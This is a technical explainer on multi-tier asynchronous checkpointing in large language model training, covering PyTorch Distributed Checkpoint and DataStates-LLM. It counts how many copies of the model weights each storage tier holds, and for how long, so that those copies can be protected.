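# Multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing in AI training, and the copies of model weights it leaves

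## What a training checkpoint contains and how its copies are counted

A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model partway through its training. It holds the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) and whatever else the training program needs to resume from the same point. Developers train large language models on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, and at that scale something often breaks. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, which had a failure every 2.8 hours over 54 days. The GPUs work in lockstep on one model, so when one fails, the whole run normally goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

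The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training, write the full state to storage, and resume. Multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing shortens the pause by copying the state into nearby memory first. Training then continues while the system moves the copy in the background to the memory of other machines, to local drives, and finally to durable storage outside the cluster. Each of these places is a tier. The method saves a great deal of computing time but leaves the weights, whole or in pieces, in more places than training requires.

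### The contents of a checkpoint

The weights are enough to run a model (engineers call this inference) but not to go on training it. Most large language models learn with Adam, an optimizer, which is a rule for turning measured error into changes to the weights. For every weight w, training computes a gradient g, the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and Adam maintains two running averages:

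m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g (the momentum)

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² (the variance)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1, so both averages change slowly. Adam then moves w by a step proportional to m/√v. A run that restarted without m and v would have to rebuild them from scratch. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for saving selected layers of a model, warns that this can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

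GPUs calculate fastest with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, but many single updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. Training programs therefore use 16-bit weights for most of the arithmetic and apply the updates to a 32-bit master copy. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, and 4 each for the master weight, the momentum and the variance. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention.

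A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, because the next training step computes fresh ones, and the 16-bit weights, because a program can rebuild them by rounding the master copy. That leaves 12 bytes per parameter. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) itemise a real checkpoint of this form, from a model with 166.7 billion parameters, in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. The 32-bit weights, the momentum and the variance take 621.1 GiB each, for a total of 1,863.3 GiB, or about 2.0 TB.

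Other systems save the 16-bit weights as well. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 14 bytes per parameter for a full snapshot, which agrees with the statement in *LLMTailor* that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Such a checkpoint contains the weights twice, once at each precision, though this may not be clear from the file names. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Maurya and colleagues list 13 GB of 16-bit parameters and 82 GB of 32-bit "optimizer" data. Momentum and variance would account for only about 56 GB of the 82, and the remaining 26 GB is roughly the size of a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Deleting only the parameter files would therefore leave a full set of weights in the optimizer files. It is safer to use the term "optimizer state" only for momentum and variance, which inference never uses.

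Everything else in a checkpoint is tiny. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the items that live in ordinary CPU memory: the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator, and the data loader's position, which records which training text the run has already read. In the 2 TB checkpoint above, these items and the optimizer's counters take up less than 0.1 GiB. They matter for an exact restart but don't affect how many copies of the weights exist.

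### How the state lies across the GPUs

The number of copies of the weights that exist before a checkpoint is saved depends on how the run divides its work. In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds the entire model, processes its own slice of the training data, and averages its gradients with the others. A run on 64 GPUs holds 64 complete copies of the weights, each usable alone. This works only for fairly small models. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that GPUs with 32 GB of memory ran out at about 1.4 billion parameters.

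The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) gives each GPU one shard, or portion, of the state and removes the duplicates in stages. The ZeRO paper gives the memory needed for a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. The number of copies can be worked out from which parts of the state each stage divides among the GPUs.

| Scheme | Memory per GPU | Complete copies, 16-bit weights | Complete copies, 32-bit weights |
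|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 120 GB | 64 | 64 |
| ZeRO stage 1: divides master weights, momentum and variance | 31.4 GB | 64 | 1 |
| ZeRO stage 2: divides gradients too | 16.6 GB | 64 | 1 |
| ZeRO stage 3: divides 16-bit weights too | 1.9 GB | 1 | 1 |

Under stage 3 and PyTorch's similar Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) method, each GPU keeps only its shard of the weights. It receives the missing weights of each layer shortly before it needs them and discards them afterwards. Both methods use about 50 percent more network traffic than plain data parallelism.

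Two further methods split the model itself. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism splits individual layers into pieces, usually among the GPUs of one machine. Runs often combine these with data parallelism, which makes the copies harder to count. Wan and colleagues give an example with eight GPUs and a model of two layers, A and B. Four GPUs hold layer A and four hold layer B. Each layer is split into halves, and two GPUs hold each half. GPU memory therefore contains two complete copies of the 16-bit weights, each spread across four GPUs. The optimizer data is split into eight different pieces, one per GPU, so there is only one copy of it.

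Not all large runs are moving towards full sharding. Tao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, moved away from it for their mixture-of-experts models, in which each word fragment passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Gathering and freeing the weights for every small batch had become too slow. In the new design, each GPU keeps its part of the 16-bit weights in place throughout a step, and only the 32-bit weights and optimizer state remain fully sharded. This change, made for speed rather than security, brings back data-parallel replicas of the 16-bit weights.

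The Olmo-core software writes each replicated piece once, from the lowest-numbered process that holds it, so the checkpoint contains one complete copy regardless of how many were in GPU memory.

### The reference run

Comparing systems by the copies they leave requires one common case, and the best documented comes from Gemini, a checkpointing system from Rice University and Amazon Web Services that has no connection with Google's Gemini models. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model of the GPT-2 type under ZeRO stage 3 on 16 Amazon machines, each with eight 40 GB GPUs. Each GPU had 9.4 GB to save. From this:

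- 9.4 GB × 128 GPUs = 1,203 GB, or about 1.2 TB for the whole checkpoint
- 1,203 GB ÷ 100 billion parameters = 12 bytes per parameter
- 9.4 GB × 8 GPUs = 75 GB per machine

Wang and colleagues do not break down the 9.4 GB, so the share of weights in it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The shard would be 9.4 GB at 12 bytes per parameter and 10.9 GB at 14. They also put the time to save MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, at 42 minutes over a link of 20 gigabits per second. That works out to 6.3 TB, or 11.9 bytes per parameter, which also supports the 12-byte figure.

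If the 12 bytes divide as they do in the Olmo-core checkpoint, the 32-bit weights take up 400 GB of the reference run's saved state, or 25 GB on each machine, and the other 800 GB is optimizer state. Rounding the weights to 16 bits reduces them to 200 GB, or 12.5 GB per machine. Someone who only wanted to run the model could keep these 16-bit weights and discard the other five sixths of the checkpoint. Each machine has 1,152 GB of host memory (the ordinary CPU memory of a machine that holds GPUs), which is slightly too little for the full checkpoint but enough for five copies of the 16-bit weights.

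### The tiers and what each survives

*Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes the path of a checkpoint from GPU memory through host memory and local storage to an external repository. Some systems also store a peer replica, a copy of one machine's shard, in the host memory of other machines. The tiers compare as follows for the reference run.

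| Tier | Link speed | Least time to move the state there | Worst failure the copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | (the live state is here) | none | none, unless another GPU holds a replica |
| Host memory | about 50 GB/s per machine | 1.5 seconds | crash of the training process |
| Another machine's memory | about 50 GB/s per machine | 1.5 seconds | loss of one machine |
| Local drive | 3.5 GB/s per drive | 21 seconds | restart of the machine |
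| Remote storage | 2.5 GB/s for the whole cluster | 8 minutes | loss of the cluster |

Wang and colleagues measured the memory and network speeds on their own machines, at about 400 gigabits per second each. Some newer hardware is faster. Tao and colleagues report 53 GB/s for a single GPU copying to host memory on its own, over a link with a specified limit of 63 GB/s. The drive speed comes from *BitSnap* (2025), which uses it to estimate that writing a 2.3 TB checkpoint of GPT-3 to one drive takes 11 minutes. In the reference run, the state is sharded, so each machine writes only its own 75 GB, and a machine with several drives can split that among them.

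All these times are lower bounds, and real systems have often taken much longer. Maurya and colleagues calculate that Gemini took about 3 seconds to checkpoint 9.4 GB per GPU, a rate of 3.13 GB/s, and they quote 1 to 4 GB/s for Microsoft's Nebula.

Remote storage is so much slower because every machine shares the same link to it. Adding machines adds host memory, local drives and network connections, but the shared link's capacity stays fixed. Sixteen machines at 400 gigabits per second each can together send 6.4 terabits per second, 320 times what the 20-gigabit-per-second link to storage can carry. At 2.5 GB/s, saving 1,203 GB takes 481 seconds, or about 8 minutes. The reference run completes nearly eight training steps in that time, at 62 seconds per step.

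The exact figure depends on the installation. Wan and colleagues report that saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs to a distributed file system at ByteDance took 200 seconds on average. At 12 bytes per parameter, that is roughly 10 GB/s, and the reference run would need about 2 minutes at that rate. Better storage reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

Using remote storage alone would be safe, but recovery from the most common failures would be slow. Each failure loses the work done since the last finished save, plus the time it takes to load that save. Even a software fault that damaged no hardware would mean reloading 1.2 TB over the slow link. A copy in host memory survives such a fault, provided that the process holding it did not die with the training process. If a machine is lost, so is its memory, and recovery needs a replica elsewhere. Han and colleagues use three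 tiers: local memory for software failures, a neighbouring machine's memory for the loss of a machine, and remote storage for the loss of a rack.

Checkpoint copies in memory are not enough on their own. TierCheck deliberately puts the peer replica in the same rack, because traffic within a rack uses fewer network resources and rack failures are rare. If that rack loses power, both in-memory copies are lost and only the copy in remote storage remains. A local drive, unlike memory, keeps its data through a reboot, but if the machine is replaced, the new machine's drive has no checkpoint on it.

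These methods predate language models. In supercomputing, "diskless" checkpointing kept checkpoints in memory, along with parity data from which the surviving machines could recompute a lost part. Other schemes stored two copies on two processors. Later, the libraries SCR, FTI and VeloC gathered a program's data on local storage and then passed it on to the shared file system. Gossman and colleagues explain that these libraries were designed for large contiguous blocks, whereas a language model produces thousands of fragments of widely varying sizes.

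### Why copies matter, and a rule for counting them

Extra copies of a checkpoint help the people who run a training cluster recover from failures, but each copy also has to be protected, since a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, an article on a report by the research organisation RAND, lists training among at least five environments in which weights need protection, and includes storage, transport, monitoring and access control among RAND's recommendations. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in a summary of how attackers reach weights, mentions faulty configuration that leaves additional copies without proper monitoring. Monitoring, encryption and access rights all depend on an inventory of copies, because no one can apply them to a copy they don't know exists.

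"How many copies are there?" turns out to be too loose a question for sharded data. A usable count records five things for each tier:

- which machines hold data in it
- what share of the state each machine holds
- how many complete copies the shards add up to
- the fewest machines that together hold one complete copy
- the residence time, meaning how long a given snapshot stays before the system overwrites or deletes it

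A complete copy here means a set of shards that together contain all the weights, whether on one machine or across many. A 16-bit and a 32-bit version of the same shard on the same GPU count once, since either can be used to run the model. Optimizer state does not count, although it takes up most of the space.

The number of copies does not determine the fewest machines needed to obtain a complete one. Suppose that two designs each keep one complete copy of the reference run's weights, the first spread over 16 machines and the second on a single machine. An intruder on one machine gets a sixteenth of the weights in the first design and all of them in the second. More copies do not always make access easier either. The eight-GPU example above has two copies of the 16-bit weights, but assembling one takes at least four GPUs.

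The number of copies also changes during training, so the steady state and the peak need separate figures. In Gemini, for example, each machine sets aside two buffers in host memory, one for the last finished checkpoint and one for the checkpoint in progress, so that a crash during a save still leaves a finished checkpoint to return to. Between saves there is one valid checkpoint, but just before a new checkpoint replaces the old one, both buffers hold full data.

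Once the new snapshot is valid, the old one is no longer needed for recovery, but its bytes stay in the buffer until the next save overwrites them. A count of valid snapshots does not include this stale data. Even a half-overwritten buffer may be useful to an intruder. It mixes weights from two nearby steps, so it can't be used for an exact restart, but weights change so little between neighbouring steps that the mixture would probably still work as a model.

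A slow storage tier can make copies stay longer in faster tiers. Han and colleagues' system can delete old snapshots from local and peer memory only after remote storage holds the corresponding full checkpoint. With the reference run's 20-gigabit link, that wait would be at least 8 minutes, however quickly the memory copies were made.

The baseline for all five entries is a reference run with the simplest design. It trains under ZeRO stage 3, writes its checkpoints directly to remote storage, and keeps only the latest one.

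| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB, of which 25 GB is 32-bit weights) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB) | 1; 2 at the end of a save | none: the store has every shard | until the next save replaces it |

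Policy affects the count for remote storage more than any other count. Wang and colleagues save a checkpoint there every three hours, the same interval the developers of the BLOOM language model used. A 60-day run that kept all of these checkpoints would end with 480 complete sets of weights from different stages of training, taking up about 580 TB.

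## The staging copy in host memory in PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint

The usual way to shorten the baseline run's 8-minute stop is to make a staging copy in host memory and keep it there until the background write to storage finishes. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training neural networks, has a built-in component for this called Distributed Checkpoint (DCP), which offers a blocking `save` and a background version, `async_save`. Several training programs build on DCP, and Wan and colleagues compare ByteCheckpoint with it.

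### How a save works

One simple way to save a sharded model is to gather the whole state on one process, which then writes a single checkpoint. Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP* that this is slow because it uses only one process's connection to storage and adds network traffic. In tests by IBM Research, PyTorch's older `torch.save` function took up to 30 minutes to save a model with 11 billion parameters. Gathering also puts a complete copy of the weights on one machine. The reference run couldn't use this method because its full checkpoint doesn't fit in one machine's host memory.

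With DCP, each process writes its own shard, and the processes exchange only descriptions of the data. PyTorch calls each process a rank, and there is normally one per GPU. A blocking save follows the sequence in PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the reference documentation:

1. Every rank makes a local plan, which lists the tensors (arrays of numbers) it has to save.
2. One rank, the coordinator, collects the plans, removes duplicates and tells each rank what to write.
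3. Every rank copies its assigned tensors out of GPU memory and writes them to storage, in at least one file per rank.
4. The coordinator writes a final file named `.metadata` and marks the checkpoint as successful.

In the second step, the coordinator removes duplicates of any tensor that data parallelism has left on several GPUs, so storage receives one copy. An option, off by default, makes the lowest-numbered rank that holds a duplicated tensor save it. Olmo-core uses the same rule.

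The metadata file records where each parameter begins in the rank files and how long it is. A run can therefore resume on a different number of GPUs, and anyone who can read the folder can reassemble the shards into a single model. If a save fails before the last step, which writes the metadata file, the folder has only rank files. PyTorch would not treat them as a finished checkpoint, but they still contain weights, and the documented sequence has no step that deletes them.

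A blocking save seems to hold only about 10 MB per GPU in host memory at a time, because the default file writer uses one thread per rank and a copy-ahead setting of 10 million bytes. Host memory never holds a complete copy, but the GPUs wait through all four steps.

### Splitting the save into two phases

The division that `async_save` relies on comes from *CheckFreq* (Mohan, Phanishayee and Chidambaram, 2021), which splits a save into a snapshot phase and a persist phase. In the *CheckFreq* slides, the snapshot puts the state into a buffer in memory and the persist phase writes that buffer to disk. Mohan and colleagues reported that frequent checkpoints of this kind cut recovery from hours to seconds while slowing training by at most 3.5 percent. *CheckFreq* built on older techniques from supercomputing and storage. An earlier system, *DeepFreeze*, wrote neural network checkpoints asynchronously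 on a supercomputer.

In PyTorch, the two phases are called staging and persistence. When a program calls `async_save`, each rank first copies its whole state into host memory. A background thread then runs the four steps of an ordinary save on that copy. In the standard version, training stops only for the staging copy. The ranks still have to exchange plans during the background phase, and those messages could collide with training messages, leaving both stuck. PyTorch's developers avoided this by giving the background save its own communication group.

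The coordinator removes duplicates during planning, but `async_save` plans after staging, so the duplicates have already reached host memory. PyTorch's official tutorial, *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, gives the extra host memory as the checkpoint size per rank multiplied by the number of ranks. Under ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP, the shards don't overlap, so the total is one checkpoint. Under plain data parallelism on 64 GPUs, the total is 64 complete copies in host memory, of which one is written to storage. FSDP also has a hybrid mode in which several groups of GPUs each hold the full state. PyTorch tells users to let only one group save in that mode, which avoids the duplicate copies.

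### Whether the buffer stays between saves

PyTorch calls the code that makes the staging copy a stager. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.staging* shows two modes for the original stager, `BlockingAsyncStager`. By default, the stager allocates new host memory for every save, and PyTorch releases that memory as soon as the write finishes. If the user turns on caching, the stager allocates one buffer at the first save, keeps it, and overwrites it at each later save.

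The cached buffer is in pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can copy into it directly. This makes staging faster, but the run permanently gives up the space. PyTorch describes this as the main drawback. (DataStates-LLM limits the cost by streaming the state through a host buffer of fixed size.)

Caching makes the existing copy last much longer without adding another. In the reference run, a buffer that PyTorch releases after the write lasts about 8 minutes. A cached buffer still holds the last snapshot when the next save begins, three hours later at the interval Wang and colleagues use for remote storage.

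### What happens when saves overlap

In PyTorch, the user is responsible for making sure that one background save finishes before the next starts. The PyTorch tutorial recommends running only one save at a time.

Without caching, every unfinished save has its own staging copy. If the reference run started a save at every 62-second step without waiting for earlier saves to finish, each save would add 75 GB to every machine, while the link to storage would take about 8 minutes to transfer one checkpoint. Host memory would fill in under 20 minutes even if it held nothing else, and each machine would by then have parts of 15 different snapshots.

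With caching, memory use stays flat, but the staging code does not check whether an earlier write is still reading the buffer. A second save could therefore overwrite data that the first has not yet written to its file, leaving that file with a mix of data from two training steps.

PyTorch's examples avoid both problems by waiting for the previous save to finish before starting the next. Kempner Institute's *kempnerforge.checkpoint.async_save*, part of a training program built on DCP, does this automatically. However, the wait means that slow storage can stop training again. If the reference run were set to save more often than every 8 minutes, it would spend the rest of the 8 minutes waiting.

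### From a background thread to a background process

Writing checkpoints in a background thread slowed training because standard Python has a global interpreter lock, which allows only one thread in a process to run Python code at a time. The training thread needs the lock to send work to the GPU, and the checkpoint thread needs it to prepare data for storage. While the checkpoint thread holds the lock, the GPU can run out of work.

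The solution was to move the write into a separate process, which has its own interpreter and lock. *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention* (Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues, 2025) describes this change and a second one, in which the ranks keep their save plans and afterwards send the coordinator only the plans that have changed. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, uses a similar arrangement, documented in *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.filesystem_async*. It extends PyTorch's file writer, copies the data to host memory, and then writes it with several threads inside a background process.

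Processes can't normally read each other's memory, but PyTorch can avoid making a second copy of the data for the checkpoint process by using shared memory, a region that both processes can open. shayon.dev's *Understanding how GIL Affects Checkpoint Performance in PyTorch Training* (2026), a personal blog post, explains that the checkpoint process reads the same physical memory that the training process filled, and that only small descriptions pass between them. Pasqualin and colleagues similarly describe a prototype of theirs that staged the state in memory that was both pinned and shared.

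The older stager's code requests pinned memory for the cached buffer but does not request shared memory, so handing the data to another process may create a second copy, at least briefly. A cautious inventory would allow for up to another 75 GB per machine during a save that uses this stager with a separate process.

### Moving the staging copy off the main thread

After these changes, training still stopped during the copy from GPU to host memory. Pasqualin and colleagues also found a way to overlap most of that copy with training. A training step has three parts: the forward pass computes the model's output, the backward pass computes the gradients, and the optimizer changes the weights. Only the optimizer changes anything in the checkpoint, so the copy can run during the forward and backward passes of the next step, as long as it finishes before the optimizer starts.

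PyTorch 2.9 added a stager, `DefaultStager`, that can make the staging copy while training continues. The training program starts a save, then runs the forward and backward passes of the next step. After the backward pass, it checks whether the copy is complete and waits if it is not. There is still one staging copy, spread over the same machines.

`DefaultStager` uses pinned and shared memory by default and keeps its buffers until the program calls `close()`. The PyTorch 2.9 reference tells users, in capital letters, to call it after the last checkpoint. According to the current PyTorch reference, the library now closes the stagers it creates, but users must still close their own. The tutorial's example, however, creates a new `DefaultStager` at every save and never closes any of them. A program copied from that example would rely on Python's automatic clean-up to release old buffers, so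 more than one snapshot might stay in host memory for a while.

### Published timings

Four published tests measured how long training stops and how much it slows afterwards.

| Test | Model and hardware | Stop, blocking save | Stop, `async_save` | Slowdown during the background write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and IBM | 7 billion parameters | 148.8 s | 6.3 s | – |
| Pasqualin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 64 H100 GPUs | nearly 50 s | under 0.5 s; 0.06 s with overlapped staging | 2.2 s in total with a thread; under 0.4 s with overlapped staging and a process |
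| Wright and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, 1,856 H200 GPUs | – | 0.78 s | lasts 436 s before the changes; 67 s with a process and cached plans |
| shayon.dev | Llama-type, 1.3 billion parameters, one H100 GPU | about 10 s | 2.4 s with a thread; 0.5 s with a process and pinned memory | steps take 50 percent longer with a thread |

The length of the stop depends mainly on how much data each GPU copies, so a larger model does not always mean a longer stop. At 12 bytes per parameter, the Llama 3 8B checkpoint is 96 GB, or 1.5 GB for each of the 64 GPUs. Copying 1.5 GB in half a second requires 3 GB/s. In the single-GPU test, the H100 copied a 7.52 GB checkpoint at about 14 GB/s with pinned memory.

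Each GPU in the reference run has 9.4 GB to copy, which would take about 3 seconds at the lower rate. At the higher rate, the eight GPUs in a machine would together exceed the machine's limit of about 50 GB/s, so the copy would take at least 1.5 seconds. The staging copy would cut the stop from 8 minutes to between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and `DefaultStager` could avoid even that stop by copying during a 62-second step.

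A save takes more training time than the stop alone, because it also slows training. In the test by Wright and colleagues, the older method stopped training for 0.78 seconds and slowed it for 436 seconds, from about 700 tokens per second to a low of 315. The slowdown lost at most the equivalent of about 240 seconds of full-speed training. The new method slowed training for 67 seconds, with a low of 372 tokens per second, for a loss of at most about 31 seconds. Wright and colleagues made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The first save of a run is still slow, at roughly 7 minutes, because the background process has to start and there is no saved plan yet.

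The blog's figures come from one rented GPU and only 25 training steps per method, with a save every five steps. Real runs save far less often, so its average step times overstate how much saving slows training. The test is still useful because it isolates the effect of the lock. When a thread wrote the checkpoint, ordinary steps rose from 108 to about 162 milliseconds during the write. Steps with a background process were also slower than normal, mostly between 160 and 230 milliseconds, which shayon.dev tentatively attributes to competition for CPU cores.

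Faster writing also shortens the time the copy is exposed in host memory. If PyTorch releases the staging buffer when the write ends, cutting the background phase from 436 to 67 seconds removes the copy about six minutes sooner.

### How long checkpoints stay in remote storage

DCP's save functions have no setting for deleting old checkpoints, so retention is up to the trainer, the program that runs the training loop. The tutorial saves each checkpoint in a new folder named after the training step, and each folder stays until a person or another program removes it.

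TorchTitan is the PyTorch team's trainer for large language models, and the chip maker AMD offers it as one option in its training software. AMD's *TorchTitan backend configuration reference* lists defaults of saving every 500 steps and keeping the ten newest checkpoints. Asynchronous saving is off by default, so a run has no staging copy unless the user turns it on. The final save contains only the weights, without optimizer state.

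The reference run takes 8.6 hours to complete 500 steps. Ten checkpoints take up 12 TB, and each is kept for about 86 hours. A 60-day run would make 167 checkpoints. The final save, in 32-bit form, would be 400 GB.

ServiceNow's *TrainingCheckpointConfig* keeps up to five checkpoints by default and deletes the oldest first. An optional setting exempts every nth checkpoint from deletion, so a run that uses it accumulates permanent copies in addition to the five recent ones.

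### The count for the reference run

The table assumes that the reference run uses `async_save`, never overlaps two saves, and follows the TorchTitan interval and retention defaults listed by AMD. The staging shards form a second complete copy of the weights inside the cluster. They are on the same 16 machines as the live weights, so an intruder would still need access to all 16 to assemble either copy.

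| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, new buffer for each save | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 during a save; 0 between saves | 16 | about 8 minutes |
| Host memory, cached pinned buffer | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | until the next save, 8.6 hours |
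| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 10; 11 at the end of a save | none: the store has every shard | about 86 hours |

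## Streaming through a fixed host buffer in DataStates-LLM

DataStates-LLM, a checkpointing engine from Argonne National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology, starts writing to storage as soon as the first data reach host memory, whereas PyTorch's stagers copy the whole state there before the background write begins. DataStates-LLM reuses a region of its fixed host buffer only after that region's contents have been written to storage. The engine plugs into DeepSpeed, a training library that implements ZeRO.

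### The time available for copying

Like PyTorch's `DefaultStager`, DataStates-LLM relies on the weights and optimizer state changing only during the optimizer's update. Maurya and colleagues found that the forward and backward passes take more than 95 percent of a training step. In the reference run, that is about 59 of the step's 62 seconds, and the copy to host memory takes only 1.5 to 3 seconds.

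Copying also interferes little with training. The data travels over the PCIe link between each GPU and its host, while the GPUs exchange training data with each other over separate links. GPUs also have dedicated copying hardware, so they can keep computing during the copy. Maurya and colleagues call this lazy copying because training waits only when an update is about to change data that has not yet been copied.

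### One save on a timeline

Before training starts, each process allocates and pins a host buffer, which it reuses for every save. In the reference run, a buffer large enough for the whole shard takes 9.4 GB per GPU, or 75 GB per machine. A save then goes as follows, counting from the end of the previous update:

1. **0 seconds.** The training program requests a checkpoint and immediately begins the next forward pass. The GPUs start copying their state to the buffer.
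2. **Under 1 second.** The first pieces arrive in host memory, and background threads begin writing them to storage while later pieces are still on the GPU.
3. **1.5 to 3 seconds.** The last piece leaves the GPU. Storage has received less than half a gigabyte from each machine, so almost the entire shard is in the buffer.
4. **59 seconds.** The backward pass ends. If any copying from the GPU were unfinished, the update would have to wait. In this case it can start at once, and the old weights remain in the buffer while the new ones replace them on the GPU.
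5. **About 8 minutes.** The last piece reaches storage. The processes confirm to each other that all their writes succeeded, and the checkpoint becomes valid.

The buffer is circular, so data that reach its end continue from the beginning. The engine frees each region once its contents are in storage, and a save that needs an occupied region waits. This prevents the mixed files that overlapping saves can produce in PyTorch. The reference run is still limited to about one save every 8 minutes, and a larger buffer would only postpone the first wait.

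With short steps or slow PCIe links, the wait before the update can also become a problem. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spreads the copy over several steps. The parts then come from different steps, so the system also copies the 16-bit gradients and uses them to bring the older parts up to date on the CPU. The paper reports up to 86.7 percent less interruption than the best earlier transfer method, but only 4.8 percent more training throughput. The reference run would gain almost nothing from this, because its copy takes only a small fraction of a step.

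### Separate handling of tensors and other objects

The 2026 version spends less time than the 2024 engine preparing data for storage. A checkpoint is a nested Python object that mixes tensors with settings, counters and other small items. Python has to serialize most of the small items, or convert them into a stream of bytes. A tensor is already a continuous block of bytes, so it doesn't need this step.

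PyTorch's `torch.save`, which DeepSpeed uses by default, serializes everything, even the tensors. Maurya and colleagues found that serialization took about 22 percent of the save time for nearly all data sizes, and that `torch.save` wrote at about 1 GB/s on machines capable of about 10 GB/s. Other engines serialize only the small items, but they do it first because they need the serialized sizes to lay out the file. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 95 GB of tensors would wait for about 40 MB of other data to be serialized.

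The 2026 version adds state providers, small software components that each read one kind of data. The provider for a tensor points the writer to the tensor's existing bytes. The provider for a Python object serializes the object and supplies the result in chunks. A composite provider combines these streams, so the writer can treat everything as bytes.

The file layout lets the engine write the large tensors first. Their sizes are known, so the engine can fix their positions in the file in advance. It appends the serialized objects as they become ready, then writes a header at the end that records where everything is. Serialization therefore overlaps with the transfer of the tensors.

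These changes also remove temporary copies of the weights from host memory. `torch.save` makes extra copies of tensors while serializing them, whereas the state providers read them in place. The new engine also writes with the `O_DIRECT` flag, which bypasses the operating system's file cache. With ordinary writes, that cache can hold another copy of recently written data outside the buffer that the engine manages.

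### Tests on the Polaris supercomputer

Maurya and colleagues tested both versions on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. Each machine has four A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, 512 GB of host memory, and a connection to a shared Lustre file system. All runs used ZeRO stage 1.

In 2024, Maurya and colleagues trained models with 3, 7, 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters on 4 to 80 GPUs and saved a checkpoint at each of five consecutive steps. They compared DataStates-LLM with DeepSpeed's blocking save, TorchSnapshot (an older PyTorch library), and their own imitation of two-phase systems such as *CheckFreq*. DataStates-LLM had 4 to 34 times the checkpointing throughput of the other methods, and its training steps were 1.23 to 4.5 times as fast.

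Maurya and colleagues calculate throughput by dividing the checkpoint's size by how long training pauses for it, so a method that does its work while training continues gets a high figure even if storage receives the data slowly. The step times are a better guide to what a training run gains.

The benefit also depends on the length of a step. In tests with up to 16 data-parallel replicas, DataStates-LLM had up to 48 times the throughput of the blocking save for the 30-billion-parameter model, but only 2.8 times for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose steps are shorter. With the 7-billion-parameter model, throughput fell as saves became more frequent, because the file system could not empty the buffer fast enough. (The abstract gives 180 GPUs as the largest scale, although these tests went up to 512.)

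For the 2026 version, Maurya and colleagues used up to 256 GPUs and saved at every step of 15-step runs. Throughput was 2 to 10 times that of the blocking save and TorchSnapshot, and 1.2 to 7 times that of the 2024 engine. They also timed the parts of one save, for one GPU's process and the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Operation | DeepSpeed's blocking save | TorchSnapshot | DataStates-LLM, 2026 |
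|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and serialization | 3.9 s | 0.026 s | 0.016 s |
| GPU to host memory | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Host memory to file | 16.1 s | 11.5 s | 3.8 s |

Most of the improvement over TorchSnapshot comes from faster writing, since TorchSnapshot had already nearly eliminated serialization time. In a 50-step run, DataStates-LLM saved every second step and finished in 195 seconds, while TorchSnapshot saved only every tenth step and took 208 seconds.

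Polaris is a favourable place to test frequent saves because 16 of its machines, at 10 GB/s each, could together write 160 GB/s, which is 64 times the bandwidth of the reference run's link to storage. The reference run should also have short pauses, since their length depends on the copy inside each machine, but its link would be too slow for saving at every step.

### What the input and output study adds

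Gossman and colleagues, two of whom also work on DataStates-LLM, compared the engine with an ideal case, a simple program that wrote the same amount of data from one large block of host memory. For a 3-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, a checkpoint was 42 GB in 132 files. Steps with a save took 1.8 times as long with DataStates-LLM as with the simple program, 3.2 times as long with TorchSnapshot, and 4.5 times as long with `torch.save`. This supports the ranking that Maurya and colleagues found, but also shows that DataStates-LLM was still well short of what the hardware could do.

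Much of the gap comes from how the data is divided into tensors and files. The test program was at most 1.2 times as fast as DataStates-LLM when every process wrote one large block, but up to 3.9 times as fast with the tensor sizes and file layouts of real models. DataStates-LLM keeps DeepSpeed's many separate files and sends many small writes, which the file system handles inefficiently. Gossman and colleagues recommend combining these into fewer files and larger writes.

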